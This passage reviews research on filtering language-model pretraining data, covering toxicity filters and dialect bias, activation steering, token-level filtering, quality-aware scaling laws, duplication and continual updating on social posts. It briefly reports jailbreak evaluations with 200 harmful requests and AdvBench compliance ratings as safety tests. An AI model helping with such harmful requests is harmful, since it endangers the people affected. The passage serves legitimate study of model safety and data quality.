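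The result of thirteen out of sixteen is less secure than it looks. Deas and colleagues chose texts that the dialect model had classified with at least 80% confidence, but their own readers had found dialect features in fewer than a third of such texts in C4. If the audit sample contained as many keyword lists as those C4 texts did, some of the low scores were justified. In a separate test on texts of known origin, eleven of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of African American speech than tweets or song lyrics. That suggests a bias against informal writing, but the test included no matching tweets in White-aligned English.

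Outsiders can't easily repeat such audits on commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that those for GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 did not mention any filtering of harmful text.

### Whether to remove toxic text at all

Even an unbiased toxicity filter may make a model worse at some tasks. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, changing one aspect of the data at a time. In one set of runs, they used Perspective to remove toxic documents from C4. The strictest setting removed 39% of the data. The resulting model wrote less toxic text, but it was worse at recognising toxicity, and its average score on question-answering tests was 2.7% lower than that of a model trained on the unfiltered data. The mildest setting removed 2% of the data and made almost no difference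 to question answering.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have done worse simply because it had less data. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since a model trained on the 46% of C4 that scored best on their quality filter still did slightly better than one trained on all of it. But the loss of toxic text isn't necessarily the cause either. Documents with high toxicity scores also tended to be long, and books contain both strong language and well-edited prose, so the toxicity filter may have removed useful text that happened to include swearing.

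Another run used the Pile, a corpus with 22 sources, without its social text. That text was about 1% of the corpus, and removing it hardly changed the average scores for question answering and toxicity detection.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that developers should judge a model after post-training, and that some toxic text in pretraining makes toxicity easier to suppress later. A language model represents many concepts as directions in the space of its internal activity. When it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

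$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here vᵢ is a vector of length 1 in the concept's direction. An entanglement of 0 means the concept is fully separate from the others. With 12 concepts in 4 dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.43 or more. In a toy model of that size, a rare concept became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model that has seen very little toxicity will entangle it with other concepts, and suppressing it will damage them too.

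To test this on a real language model, the researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Each version got the same amount of C4, plus enough posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules, to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of its training data. The totals ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained each version twice.

The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict whether a text is toxic from the activity of one part of the model. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained on clean data (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). This average gain is small, but more probes reached high accuracy, which matters because the researchers' method for suppressing toxicity uses only the parts of the model with the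 most accurate probes.

That method, steering, pushes the activity of the model's 30 most accurate parts away from the toxic direction as the model writes, without changing any parameters. Perspective then scores the model's responses to two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, from 0 to 100. Loss on ordinary text measures how much steering harms the model in general.

| Steering | ToxiGen: clean / 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean / 10% 4chan | Loss: clean / 10% 4chan |
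|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, as expected. With steering, it was less toxic than the clean model at every strength. The benefit was greatest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data and shrank at higher percentages.

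However, the same strength of steering raises the two models' loss by different amounts, so it is fairer to compare them at similar loss. On ToxiGen the 4chan model still does much better, since with weak steering it is less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and its loss is much lower. On RealToxicityPrompts the advantage can disappear. Medium steering of the 4chan model gives a toxicity of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, while strong steering of the clean model gives 13.3 at 2.88.

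The effect also depends on the kind of post-training. Li and colleagues tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. After this training, toxicity on ToxiGen was 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the model trained on data with 10% 4chan. After ordinary training on example answers, the gap was under two points.

Li and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a model, using an automated attack with 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on both the clean model and the one with 10% 4chan data. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. With 200 requests, that difference could be due to chance.

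These results are reasonable evidence against deleting toxic text automatically, but weak evidence for adding 4chan to a large commercial model's training data. The models had only a billion parameters, and apart from the jailbreak test, the researchers measured only one kind of harm, toxic language. Steering also requires access to a model's internal activity, which developers have but most users don't. The researchers didn't test the same amount of polite forum talk, so some of the benefit could come from informal conversation rather than toxicity. The toxicity scores come from Perspective, which showed racial biases similar to those of the classifiers Sap and colleagues trained.

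### Filtering words instead of whole posts

Developers can filter out individual tokens and keep the rest of a document. Rathi and Radford (2026) tried two ways of doing this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. In loss masking, the model still reads an unwanted token as context but isn't trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

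The researchers tried to keep models from learning medicine while leaving related knowledge, such as biology, intact. They used a classifier with 224 million parameters to mark medical tokens, then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the filtered text. Medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge, which models this small could not show. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering damaged biology knowledge less than dropping whole documents did.

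Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. With token removal, the largest model was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. On two medical exams, the largest filtered models scored close to chance.

Rathi and Radford also trained the filtered models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, and it still answered ordinary questions. This seems to contradict Longpre and Li, who found that models with less toxic training data were worse at recognising toxicity. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a filtered model can easily tell medical words from others because it has hardly trained on them. Toxicity often consists of familiar words in a hostile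 context, so filtering may not make it easier to recognise. Their filtered models also struggled to tell one field of medicine from another, which fits this explanation.

Token filtering lets a developer filter out one swear word in a friendly thirty-token post and keep the other twenty-nine tokens. But posts are short, and removing a token takes away some of the little context they have, so loss masking might suit them better. Token filtering also depends on good labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Errors biased against a dialect could do a different kind of damage, because the filter would keep the dialect speakers' posts but stop the model from learning to use some of their words.

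The results by scale also matter for text that a filter removes by mistake. If that text follows the same pattern as medicine, larger models will fall further behind unfiltered models of their own size on it, even while they improve in absolute terms. This is only a possibility for dialect, because Rathi and Radford's filter aimed to remove everything on its subject, whereas C4's blocklist left more than half of the pages classed as African American English, and a large model may need only a modest number of examples to learn a dialect well.

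## Choosing how strictly to filter for a model's size

Most quality filters score each text, and the developer chooses the cut-off. A stricter cut-off removes more spam but also more good text, which leaves less to train on. The right cut-off could depend on the model's size, because a small model needs so little text that its developer can discard most of what is available, while the developer of a very large one may need nearly all of it.

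### A scaling law with a term for quality

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula to their losses. Researchers call it the Chinchilla scaling law:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and L is the loss. The first term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the constants A and α set how quickly it falls as the model grows. The second term is the loss from limited data, which B and β control in the same way. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless data, since nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next.

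The formula treats every token as equally useful. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a term for quality:

$$L(N, D, Q) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{Q^{\gamma} D^{\beta}} + E$$

Q is 1 for clean data and falls towards 0 as the data gets worse. The simplest way to set it is 1 minus the share of corrupt texts, so a dataset with 20% corrupt texts has a Q of 0.8. The constant γ sets how much the loss rises as quality falls.

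The new term rests on the idea of effective sample size, which is that a noisy dataset teaches a model as much as a smaller clean one would. Rewriting the second term shows how much smaller:

$$\frac{B}{Q^{\gamma} D^{\beta}} = \frac{B}{\left(D \times Q^{\gamma/\beta}\right)^{\beta}}$$

So D tokens of quality Q are equivalent to D × Q^(γ/β) clean tokens. If γ equals β, this is D × Q, and 100 billion tokens with a Q of 0.8 are equivalent to 80 billion clean ones.

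Some errors do more damage than that. Subramanyam and colleagues cite a classic result about yes-or-no labels, which says that if a random share η of the labels is wrong, D labels are worth only D(1 − 2η)² correct ones. With 20% wrong, the data keeps only 36% of its value, because wrong labels also counteract right ones. A post that reverses a fact may be more like a wrong label than like a typing error.

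To estimate the constants, the researchers trained a small eight-layer language model on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of C4. They corrupted between none and half of the texts by swapping half the tokens in each for random ones. They ran every combination three times, which made 63 runs. Both β and γ came out at about 0.40, so D × Q is a good approximation for this kind of noise. (The paper describes the decline in effective data as slower than proportional because γ is below 1, but what matters is how γ compares with β.)

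Corrupting a fifth of the texts raised the loss by an average of 0.11 at 100 million tokens, 0.04 at 1 billion and 0.025 at 10 billion. The penalty shrank with more data, as it should under the law, but more slowly than the fitted constants imply. They give a penalty of only about 0.015 at 10 billion tokens.

The experiment used only one size of language model, so it can't show whether large models handle noise better than small ones. It also tested only artificial noise with no direction. Errors biased in one direction don't average out, and a single number such as Q can't describe them.

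### A worked example

Subramanyam and colleagues quote one set of Chinchilla constants: A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28 and E = 1.69. They print the two exponents with a stray minus sign, which would make the loss rise as models grow. The table uses these constants for two models, each with 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb based on the Chinchilla work. Effective data is calculated as D × Q.

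| | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from limited size | 0.354 | 0.074 |
| Loss from limited data, if clean | 0.536 | 0.148 |
| Loss that always remains | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Total with clean data | 2.580 | 1.912 |
| Added loss when Q = 0.8 | 0.035 | 0.010 |
| Extra tokens needed to offset the noise | 5 billion (25%) | 500 billion (25%) |
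| Extra parameters needed instead | about 35% | about 50% |

The noise adds less than a third as much to the larger model's loss as to the smaller one's, but making up for it doesn't take a proportionally smaller increase in data or parameters. Both developers need 25% more tokens, because 1/0.8 is 1.25, and for the larger model that means another 500 billion. If they offset the noise with more parameters instead, the larger model needs a bigger percentage increase than the smaller one.

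### When a perfect filter gains nothing

Suppose a developer has a trillion tokens, of which 80% are good, and a filter that never makes a mistake. Filtering leaves 800 billion clean tokens. Under the D × Q rule, the unfiltered trillion also counts as 800 billion clean tokens, so the loss is the same either way. The filter only reduces the computing power needed for training by a fifth. A real filter also removes some good text, so it would make the model worse.

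If the developer has only enough computing power to train on 100 billion tokens, the filter helps because it raises their worth from 80 billion to 100 billion tokens. Filtering therefore helps much more when computing power is scarce than when text is scarce.

Large developers could run short of filtered text. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used filtered corpus, keeps between 1% and 2% of a 240-trillion-token crawl, or about 3.8 trillion tokens. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would need 20 trillion tokens, so its developer would have to go through the corpus more than five times or filter less strictly.

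### Training on the unfiltered web

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested what happens when text is scarce but computing power is plentiful. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters, often going through the same sample many times. For each dataset, they looked for the lowest loss that any model could reach, however much compute the training took.

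On the smallest sample, they compared the raw text with five filtered versions.

| Filter | What it keeps | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Common words | Documents with at least two uses of words like "the" and "with" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Documents without much repeated text | 45.3% |
| English | Documents that a language detector classes as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass all of the above and some similar rules | 13% |
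| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb documents that also pass deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

After 100 billion tokens of training, the 15-million-parameter model still did worse with raw text than with any of the four looser filters, and the gap showed no sign of closing. Models with 330 million parameters or more also did worse with raw text at first, but eventually did better with it than with any of the five filters. Larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a billion-parameter model trained on raw text.

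In the experiments by Mohri and colleagues, noise harmed the tiny model but not the larger ones. That is hard to reconcile with the quality-aware scaling law, in which Q appears only beside D, so the same noisy dataset adds the same amount to the loss of a tiny model and a huge one. The effect of noise seems to depend on N as well.

The comparison with the strictest filter was a little unfair, because that filter kept only 2.1% of the 670 million tokens, or about 14 million. The researchers repeated it with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, and the raw sample still did better with a large enough model and enough training. The raw sample's advantage over the English-filtered text is more surprising, because more than 70% of the raw tokens failed that filter, yet keeping them lowered the loss on English text. Developers of large models may therefore have less need for language detectors,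 which often misjudge short posts.

On larger samples, Mohri and colleagues compared raw text only with RefinedWeb. For a billion-parameter model, raw text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass through a sample of 670 million raw tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. For an 80-million-parameter model, raw text never overtook RefinedWeb on the 10-billion-token sample. From this pattern, they estimated that raw text would come out ahead for all 240 trillion tokens of the crawl in a training run of about 10³⁰ FLOPs, or basic arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest current runs.

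Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token. At 10³⁰ FLOPs, four passes through 240 trillion tokens would imply a model with around 170 trillion parameters, while Inkling has just under one trillion. The projection also extrapolates 24,000-fold from results on 10 billion tokens, so it is better evidence that a crossover exists than of where it lies. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important wherever computing power is the constraint.

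### Adding junk on purpose

To test how much junk text a model could tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds to the 670-million-token sample. The first was random strings, made by inventing 10,000 meaningless words of three to eight letters and chaining them into documents. The second was real web pages that weren't already in the sample, with their words in random order.

Both the random strings and the scrambled pages hurt the 15-million-parameter model. The random strings did less harm as models grew, and a small amount, 20%, even helped slightly, perhaps because it made the model less likely to memorise its data. After about 11 billion tokens of training, the 330-million-parameter model did better with the scrambled pages than without them, unless they outnumbered the original text by eight to one. Even at that ratio, its loss was still falling when training stopped.

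Scrambled text keeps some information. If someone shuffles "The capital of France is Paris", the words "France" and "Paris" still appear together, and a large model can learn that they are connected. But it must also learn not to write scrambled sentences itself. The researchers suggest that a large enough model can handle the two kinds of text separately, and they prove a version of this for a very simple linear model. Suppose the data mixes several tasks whose inputs don't overlap, so the model can always tell which task it faces. Its lowest possible error is then

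$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho} \sigma_j^2 + \text{noise}$$

Here r is the number of independent patterns the model can store, ρ is the number in the data, and σ_j is the strength of the jth strongest pattern. If r is smaller than ρ, the model doesn't store the weakest patterns, and a strong pattern in the junk can displace a weaker one in the good text. If r is at least ρ, the sum is zero and the junk does no harm.

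The proof assumes that the model can tell junk from good text, which it can only do after reading some of the text. When Mohri and colleagues measured the loss on only the first token of each document, the model trained with scrambled pages lost its advantage, because no model can recognise a scrambled document before reading any of it. They don't consider this important, since most uses of a language model involve more than a few tokens. It may matter more for posts, because a thirty-token post gives a model little evidence of what kind of text it is. Large models may therefore be worse at setting aside junk posts than junk pages, but nobody has yet repeated the experiment on posts.

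### How quickly to loosen the filter

Most developers can choose how much of their data to keep, and Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) compared several options in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. Their filter ranks web documents by how closely they resemble questions from ten standard tests. They trained models for one pass over the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of the tokens, then used scaling laws to estimate which percentage would produce the best scores at each level of computing power.

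The best setting became looser as computing power grew. On a corpus called Nemotron-CC, the best percentage to keep was

$$F = 4 \times 10^{-5} \times C^{0.25}$$

where C is the number of FLOPs. With ten times the computing power, a developer would keep 1.8 times as much text. On a second corpus, DCLM-RefinedWeb, the exponent was 0.14, which means keeping only 1.4 times as much. At 10²³ FLOPs, the best of the four settings was 30% for Nemotron-CC and 10% for DCLM-RefinedWeb. Both corpora had already gone through some filtering, so keeping 100% of either is not the same as training on the raw web.

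Small differences in the exponent have large effects when a formula is extrapolated far. The Nemotron-CC formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which is within reach of today's developers, while the formula for the other corpus doesn't reach it until about 10³⁰. The second figure matches the projection by Mohri and colleagues, but the match means little, because changing the exponent from 0.14 to 0.145 would cut the figure about tenfold, and Mizrahi and colleagues warn that their formula may not hold near 100%.

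Model size appears to matter as well as the length of training. When Mizrahi and colleagues kept the model at 6.6 billion parameters and only added tokens, the exponent on Nemotron-CC fell to 0.13. They credit Goyal and colleagues (2024) with an earlier version of the finding. That work found that, among models that match images to captions, larger ones did better with looser filters when data was scarce and had to be repeated during training. Mizrahi and colleagues saw the shift without repeating data.

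Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, looked for the same pattern with ordinary quality classifiers and didn't find it. They varied the cut-off, the model size, the length of training and the reference collection of good text. The best cut-off varied, but with no clear trend once they allowed for noise in the test scores. They think the trend Mizrahi and colleagues saw came from extrapolation. This criticism is fair for the 30% setting, since the models used for the fit were all trained with less than 10²² FLOPs and the shift to 30% comes at around 10²³. It applies less to the shift from 3% to 10%, which falls near the top of the range Mizrahi and colleagues trained. The two teams also used different filters, so both results could be right.

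Filtering still helps at ordinary scales. Mizrahi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens of the best-ranked text, and it averaged 66.5% on the ten tests, against 63.3% without filtering. Across the scales they fitted, unfiltered training needed 4.7 times as much computing power to reach the same score. This doesn't contradict Mohri and colleagues, because these runs had enough text to avoid reusing any.

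But the gain depended on the tests used. On 39 other tests, the same filtered model scored 44.2%, matching the unfiltered one. A filter based on those 39 tests raised the score to 46.4%. So a developer who tunes a filter's strictness on a few tests may be choosing a setting that is best only for those tests.

### What a high quality score rewards

Nait Saada and colleagues also explain why a quality score may not track quality. A classifier trained to separate good reference text from ordinary web text ideally gives a document x the score

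$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where p_good(x) is how likely the document is to appear in the reference collection and p_web(x) is how likely it is to appear on the web in general. A document can score well because it resembles the reference text or because it is unlike ordinary web text. If casual conversation is common on the web and rare in the reference collection, a chatty post will score badly however accurate it is. The reverse can also happen. DCLM-Baseline's classifier learned what good text looks like partly from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple language, so a post in that style has an advantage.

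In one case, the classifier largely measured length. It learned to prefer short documents because the texts in its reference collection, OpenOrca, were shorter than those in the web corpus. Removing the shortest texts from OpenOrca didn't remove the bias, which disappeared only when the researchers chose web examples of matching length. With a classifier like that, a stricter cut-off could fill the dataset with posts simply because they are short.

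As the researchers tightened the filter, the models' scores on school science questions generally rose. With most reference collections, however, their loss on the collection fell at first and then rose. For two collections, models trained on strictly filtered data were worse at predicting the reference text than models trained on the unfiltered corpus. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that these filters work mainly by removing bad text. That favours using a moderate cut-off over searching for a tiny, perfect dataset.

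They also found that training on "better" text made a model better at predicting "worse" text when "worse" meant that more of the documents had their words shuffled, but not consistently when a quality classifier decided which text was worse. So a developer who wants a model to understand informal posts can't assume that training it on polished text will work.

### Reposts and other copies

Popular posts also appear many times, and copies affect training differently from random junk. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on educational web text. In each run, 90% of the tokens came from documents that appeared once, and 10% came from a smaller set of repeated documents. The researchers varied only the makeup of that 10%, from many documents with a few copies each to a few documents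 with thousands of copies each.

Repeats did the most damage when the set of repeated documents was medium-sized and copied a moderate number of times. Such a set is too big to memorise without using much of the model's capacity, and it appears often enough to distort what the model learns. A tiny set is easy to memorise and takes up little capacity, while a large set with few copies is almost like fresh text. At the worst point, the loss was typically about 3% higher than without repeats. Because loss falls so slowly as computing power increases, even that difference meant a considerable waste of computing power.

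| | 34 million parameters | 344 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Most damaging number of copies | about 1,400 | about 155 |
| Size of the repeated set | about 50,000 tokens | about 4.5 million tokens |
| Computing power wasted at the worst point | 19% | 33% |

So within this range, the harm from copies grew with the size of the model, while the harm from random junk shrank. The most damaging number of copies also fell, almost in inverse proportion to the number of parameters. That trend can't continue for ever. Extended to about 60 billion parameters, it gives fewer than one copy, which is meaningless. (The paper's abstract describes the most damaging amount of repeated data as growing faster than computing power, but its own fitted exponent is 0.93, so it grows slightly more slowly.)

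A simple average shows why copies are so harmful. Suppose 1,000 people each estimate the lead level in Eastmere's water, and their errors are independent. Now add one more estimate that appears 100 times because people reposted it. The effective sample size of a weighted average is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights:

$$\frac{(1000 + 100)^2}{1000 \times 1^2 + 1 \times 100^2} = \frac{1{,}210{,}000}{11{,}000} = 110$$

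The average of these 1,100 posts is only as reliable as an average from 110 separate people. The copies all share the same error, so averaging can't cancel it out, and reposting makes noise act like bias. Chudnovsky and colleagues analysed a linear regression in which copies have the same effect, and found the same peak in the middle as in their language models.

In the worst case for the 344-million-parameter model, the repeated set is equivalent to 150,000 posts of thirty tokens, each with about 155 copies. A platform archive could easily contain that much repetition if it stored every repost as a separate text. Removing exact duplicates would solve most of the problem. The experiment didn't cover reworded copies, which are harder to catch, so how much damage they do is still unknown.

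If forty thousand accounts reposted the Eastmere rumour word for word, however, those copies would come to 1.2 million tokens, and the model could memorise the sentence using little of its capacity. It would have learned the rumour very well, but its average loss on other text might barely change and couldn't be used to detect this.

These results also complicate the case for unfiltered data. Mohri and colleagues used small random samples, which contain far fewer duplicates than the full crawl because two copies of the same page rarely land in the same sample. They don't expect this to change their conclusions, partly because their models went through the data many times anyway. But those passes repeated every document equally often, and Chudnovsky and colleagues found the damage when some documents appeared far more often than others. A developer who loosens a quality filter would be wise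 to keep removing duplicates.

### What loss and test scores leave out

Mohri and colleagues measured loss on C4, on a collection of educational web pages, and on a set of AI-written texts. All three are tidier than social media, and C4 contains very little African American English. A model could get much better or worse at understanding that dialect while barely changing its average loss on these datasets. Training on unfiltered text would bring back the harmless posts that toxicity filters wrongly remove. This could be one of its main benefits, but these experiments couldn't detect it.

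They couldn't detect most safety problems either. None of the models went through post-training, and nobody checked whether they became more abusive or more likely to help with dangerous requests. Longpre and colleagues had found that models trained on unfiltered text write more toxic text. But a developer can use a loose filter for quality and a separate, narrow one for specific dangerous content.

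Mohri and colleagues accept that their results don't cover false text that looks just like good text, which is the most serious gap. They expect that a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would learn the wrong capital. Random strings are easy to set aside because they look different from good text, unlike well-written falsehoods.

Their appendix describes when a filter would help. They treat a large model's answer as a vote among the training texts most similar to the question. If a share P of those texts is correct, and a filter keeps a share a of the correct ones and b of the wrong ones, the correct share afterwards is

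$$P' = \frac{P \times a}{P \times a + (1 - P) \times b}$$

The filter helps only if it keeps a smaller share of the wrong texts (b) than of the correct ones (a). Suppose 60% of the texts about Eastmere's water correctly describe it as safe. A filter that keeps a random half of the texts leaves that figure at about 60%. One that prefers polished writing might keep 60% of the rumours, because they read like news, and only 40% of the residents' casual replies, which would lower the correct share to 50%. A filter that could check facts, keeping 90% of the correct texts and 30% of the wrong ones, would raise it to 82%. These figures don't show whether larger models repeat more falsehoods, which requires testing the models' answers.

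Mohri and colleagues argue that the web contains few outright contradictions of established facts. They searched Common Crawl for documents related to test questions in four subjects and had GPT5-mini judge whether each document supported or refuted the correct answer. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 refuted it. The ratios were similar for college biology and medical genetics, and the researchers found no refutations for world religions.

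That is reassuring about textbook knowledge, which encyclopedias, schools and universities repeat all over the web. But if hardly anyone had written about one town's water supply before the rumour began, a few hundred posts could outnumber every accurate page on the subject.

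## Updating a model on recent posts

A model's training text stops at a cut-off date, so the model misses later events, such as Eastmere replacing its lead pipes or a minister resigning, and new words that people start using on X. Retraining from scratch would bring the model up to date, but it costs about as much as training it the first time. Continual pretraining on newer text is cheaper, and posts suit this purpose because little other text is as recent. But an update can damage abilities the model already had, and on some tests posts do more damage than the same amount of ordinary web text.

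### How quickly models age

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained two 287-million-parameter models on equal amounts of text and tested both on articles from 2018 and 2019. One model's training text ended in September 2017, while the other's included text from the test years. They compared the models' perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

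On the largest news collection, the older model had a perplexity of 21.3, 16% higher than the newer model's 18.4. The difference was 6% on a smaller news collection and 8% on scientific abstracts. The gap widened as the test articles got further from the cut-off. Names and numbers went out of date fastest, and politics and sport went out of date faster than lifestyle topics.

The older model's perplexity on words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", was about 110 overall. It was 695 the first time such a word appeared in an article and 76 the second time, if the first mention was still in the model's input. So the model could copy a new word it had just read, and live retrieval depends on this ability.

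Larger models got worse on newer text in the same way, and a model with newer data could beat one that was 60% larger but out of date, although all of these models were tiny by current standards. Small updates on the incoming articles cut perplexity on new words from 110 to 66 but barely changed overall perplexity.

In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) kept training language models on newer tweets, which made the models better at handling later tweets.

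### Why new text erases old abilities

Each step of an update shifts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the new text. That loss doesn't measure how well the model still predicts the old text, so the update can make those predictions worse, which researchers call forgetting.

One cause of forgetting is that some tokens are missing from the new text. Training makes the right next token more likely and every other token less likely, so if a token never appears in the new text, training only lowers its probability. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found that forgetting was concentrated in the output parameters for such tokens, in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The training signal that lowers each probability is tiny, but Adam, a widely used training algorithm, rescales small signals into full-sized changes. Developers can therefore rank possible update datasets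 by risk before training by counting tokens. A dataset of posts would presumably rank as risky for programming and mathematics, since few posts contain the symbols these use.

A model can also forget what it learned in one update during the next. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) reports that the concepts GPT-2 Large learned most strongly also tended to be the ones it forgot most.

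The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing older text into the update. The developer then trains on a combined loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{old}}$$

Here λ sets how heavily the old text counts. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) showed that a developer without the original training data can instead use text that the model generated before the update. The most reliable version of L_old measured how far the model's predictions had moved from its earlier ones and penalised any change.

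Replay works less well when a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so one with 6 million parameters could hold about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. A model of that size that they had trained on 100 billion tokens could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on only 20 tokens per parameter could learn more Spanish without getting worse at English.

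Among models with equal pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less because they had more spare capacity. The small model that had almost no spare capacity was trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter. Inkling was trained on 45 trillion tokens, which is about 46 per parameter, or 1,100 per active parameter. By that measure, very large models should have plenty of capacity for new posts.

The evidence on size is mixed, though. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, cites work by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting during fine-tuning got worse as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. The larger models may have forgotten more because they performed better to begin with and so had more to lose, whereas the models in Marek's comparison started with equal performance.

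### Ten years of monthly updates

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested updating over a much longer period. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on web pages from May 2013, then updated it 113 times, once for each later crawl up to July 2024. As a benchmark, they trained a model from scratch on text from the whole period. The table gives each method's loss relative to that benchmark, so lower is better.

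| Method | Training tokens | Loss on older months | Loss on the current month |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 440 billion | +0.082 | −0.011 |
| Half new text, half old | 440 billion | +0.007 | +0.007 |
| Half and half, with smaller steps in later updates | 440 billion | −0.002 | +0.016 |
| Retraining from scratch about every two years | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | +0.037 |

The updated model, trained with replay and progressively lower learning rates, did about as well as the retrained ones on older text and better on current text, using 2.6 times less computing power. The learning rate sets how far each batch of text can shift the parameters. For updates without replay, the best starting rate was thirty times lower than in the first round of training.

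Replay was less useful for subjects that change quickly. It improved predictions of answers on a mathematics forum but worsened predictions for Stack Overflow, a programming forum, and for the documentation of PyTorch, a fast-changing programming tool. The same could happen with Eastmere, because if half of each update is old text, some of that text will still describe the lead pipes. Li, Armandpour and colleagues suggest that future work could add dates to training documents, which might help a model distinguish the two periods.

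Model size mattered less than replay. Without replay, a 1-billion-parameter model's loss on older months was 0.079 above the benchmark for its size, and a 3-billion-parameter model's was 0.072 above. When half the training text was old, the gaps were 0.028 and 0.024.

### The "Brain Rot" experiment

These updates used web pages. In the best-known experiment on posts, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on popular, shallow posts makes a model worse at unrelated tasks such as science questions. Their paper, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, borrows a slang term for the effects of too much trivial online content.

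They started with a million public Twitter posts from 2021 to 2023 and defined junk in two ways. Under the engagement definition, a junk post had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Under the quality definition, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, separated junk, such as clickbait, conspiracy theories and boasting, from thoughtful or informative posts. Its labels agreed with those of three human readers 76% of the time.

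Each dataset had 1.22 million tokens, about as much as people on X write in ten seconds at the posting rate SpaceX reports. The researchers trained four models on each dataset, going through it three times: Llama 3 8B, from Meta, and Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. All four had already been post-trained, and training on raw posts could disrupt how they answered questions. The researchers therefore gave every model, including the originals used for comparison, further training on 5,000 example answers from the Alpaca collection.

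The main reasoning test was ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions, with the models instructed to think step by step. (The paper's summary of its tests mistakenly describes ARC as visual puzzles, which belong to a different test with the same initials.) RULER tests whether a model can find and combine details in a long text. For safety, GPT-4o rated how far the models complied with harmful requests from AdvBench.

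When junk was defined by engagement, Llama 3 8B scored 72.1 on ARC-Challenge and 89.7 on RULER after training on the control posts, and 57.2 and 71.0 after training on junk. Mixtures of the two mostly scored in between, but the scores did not fall evenly as the share of junk rose. With 20% junk, the model scored 71.2 on ARC-Challenge and 89.7 on RULER, almost the same as with none.

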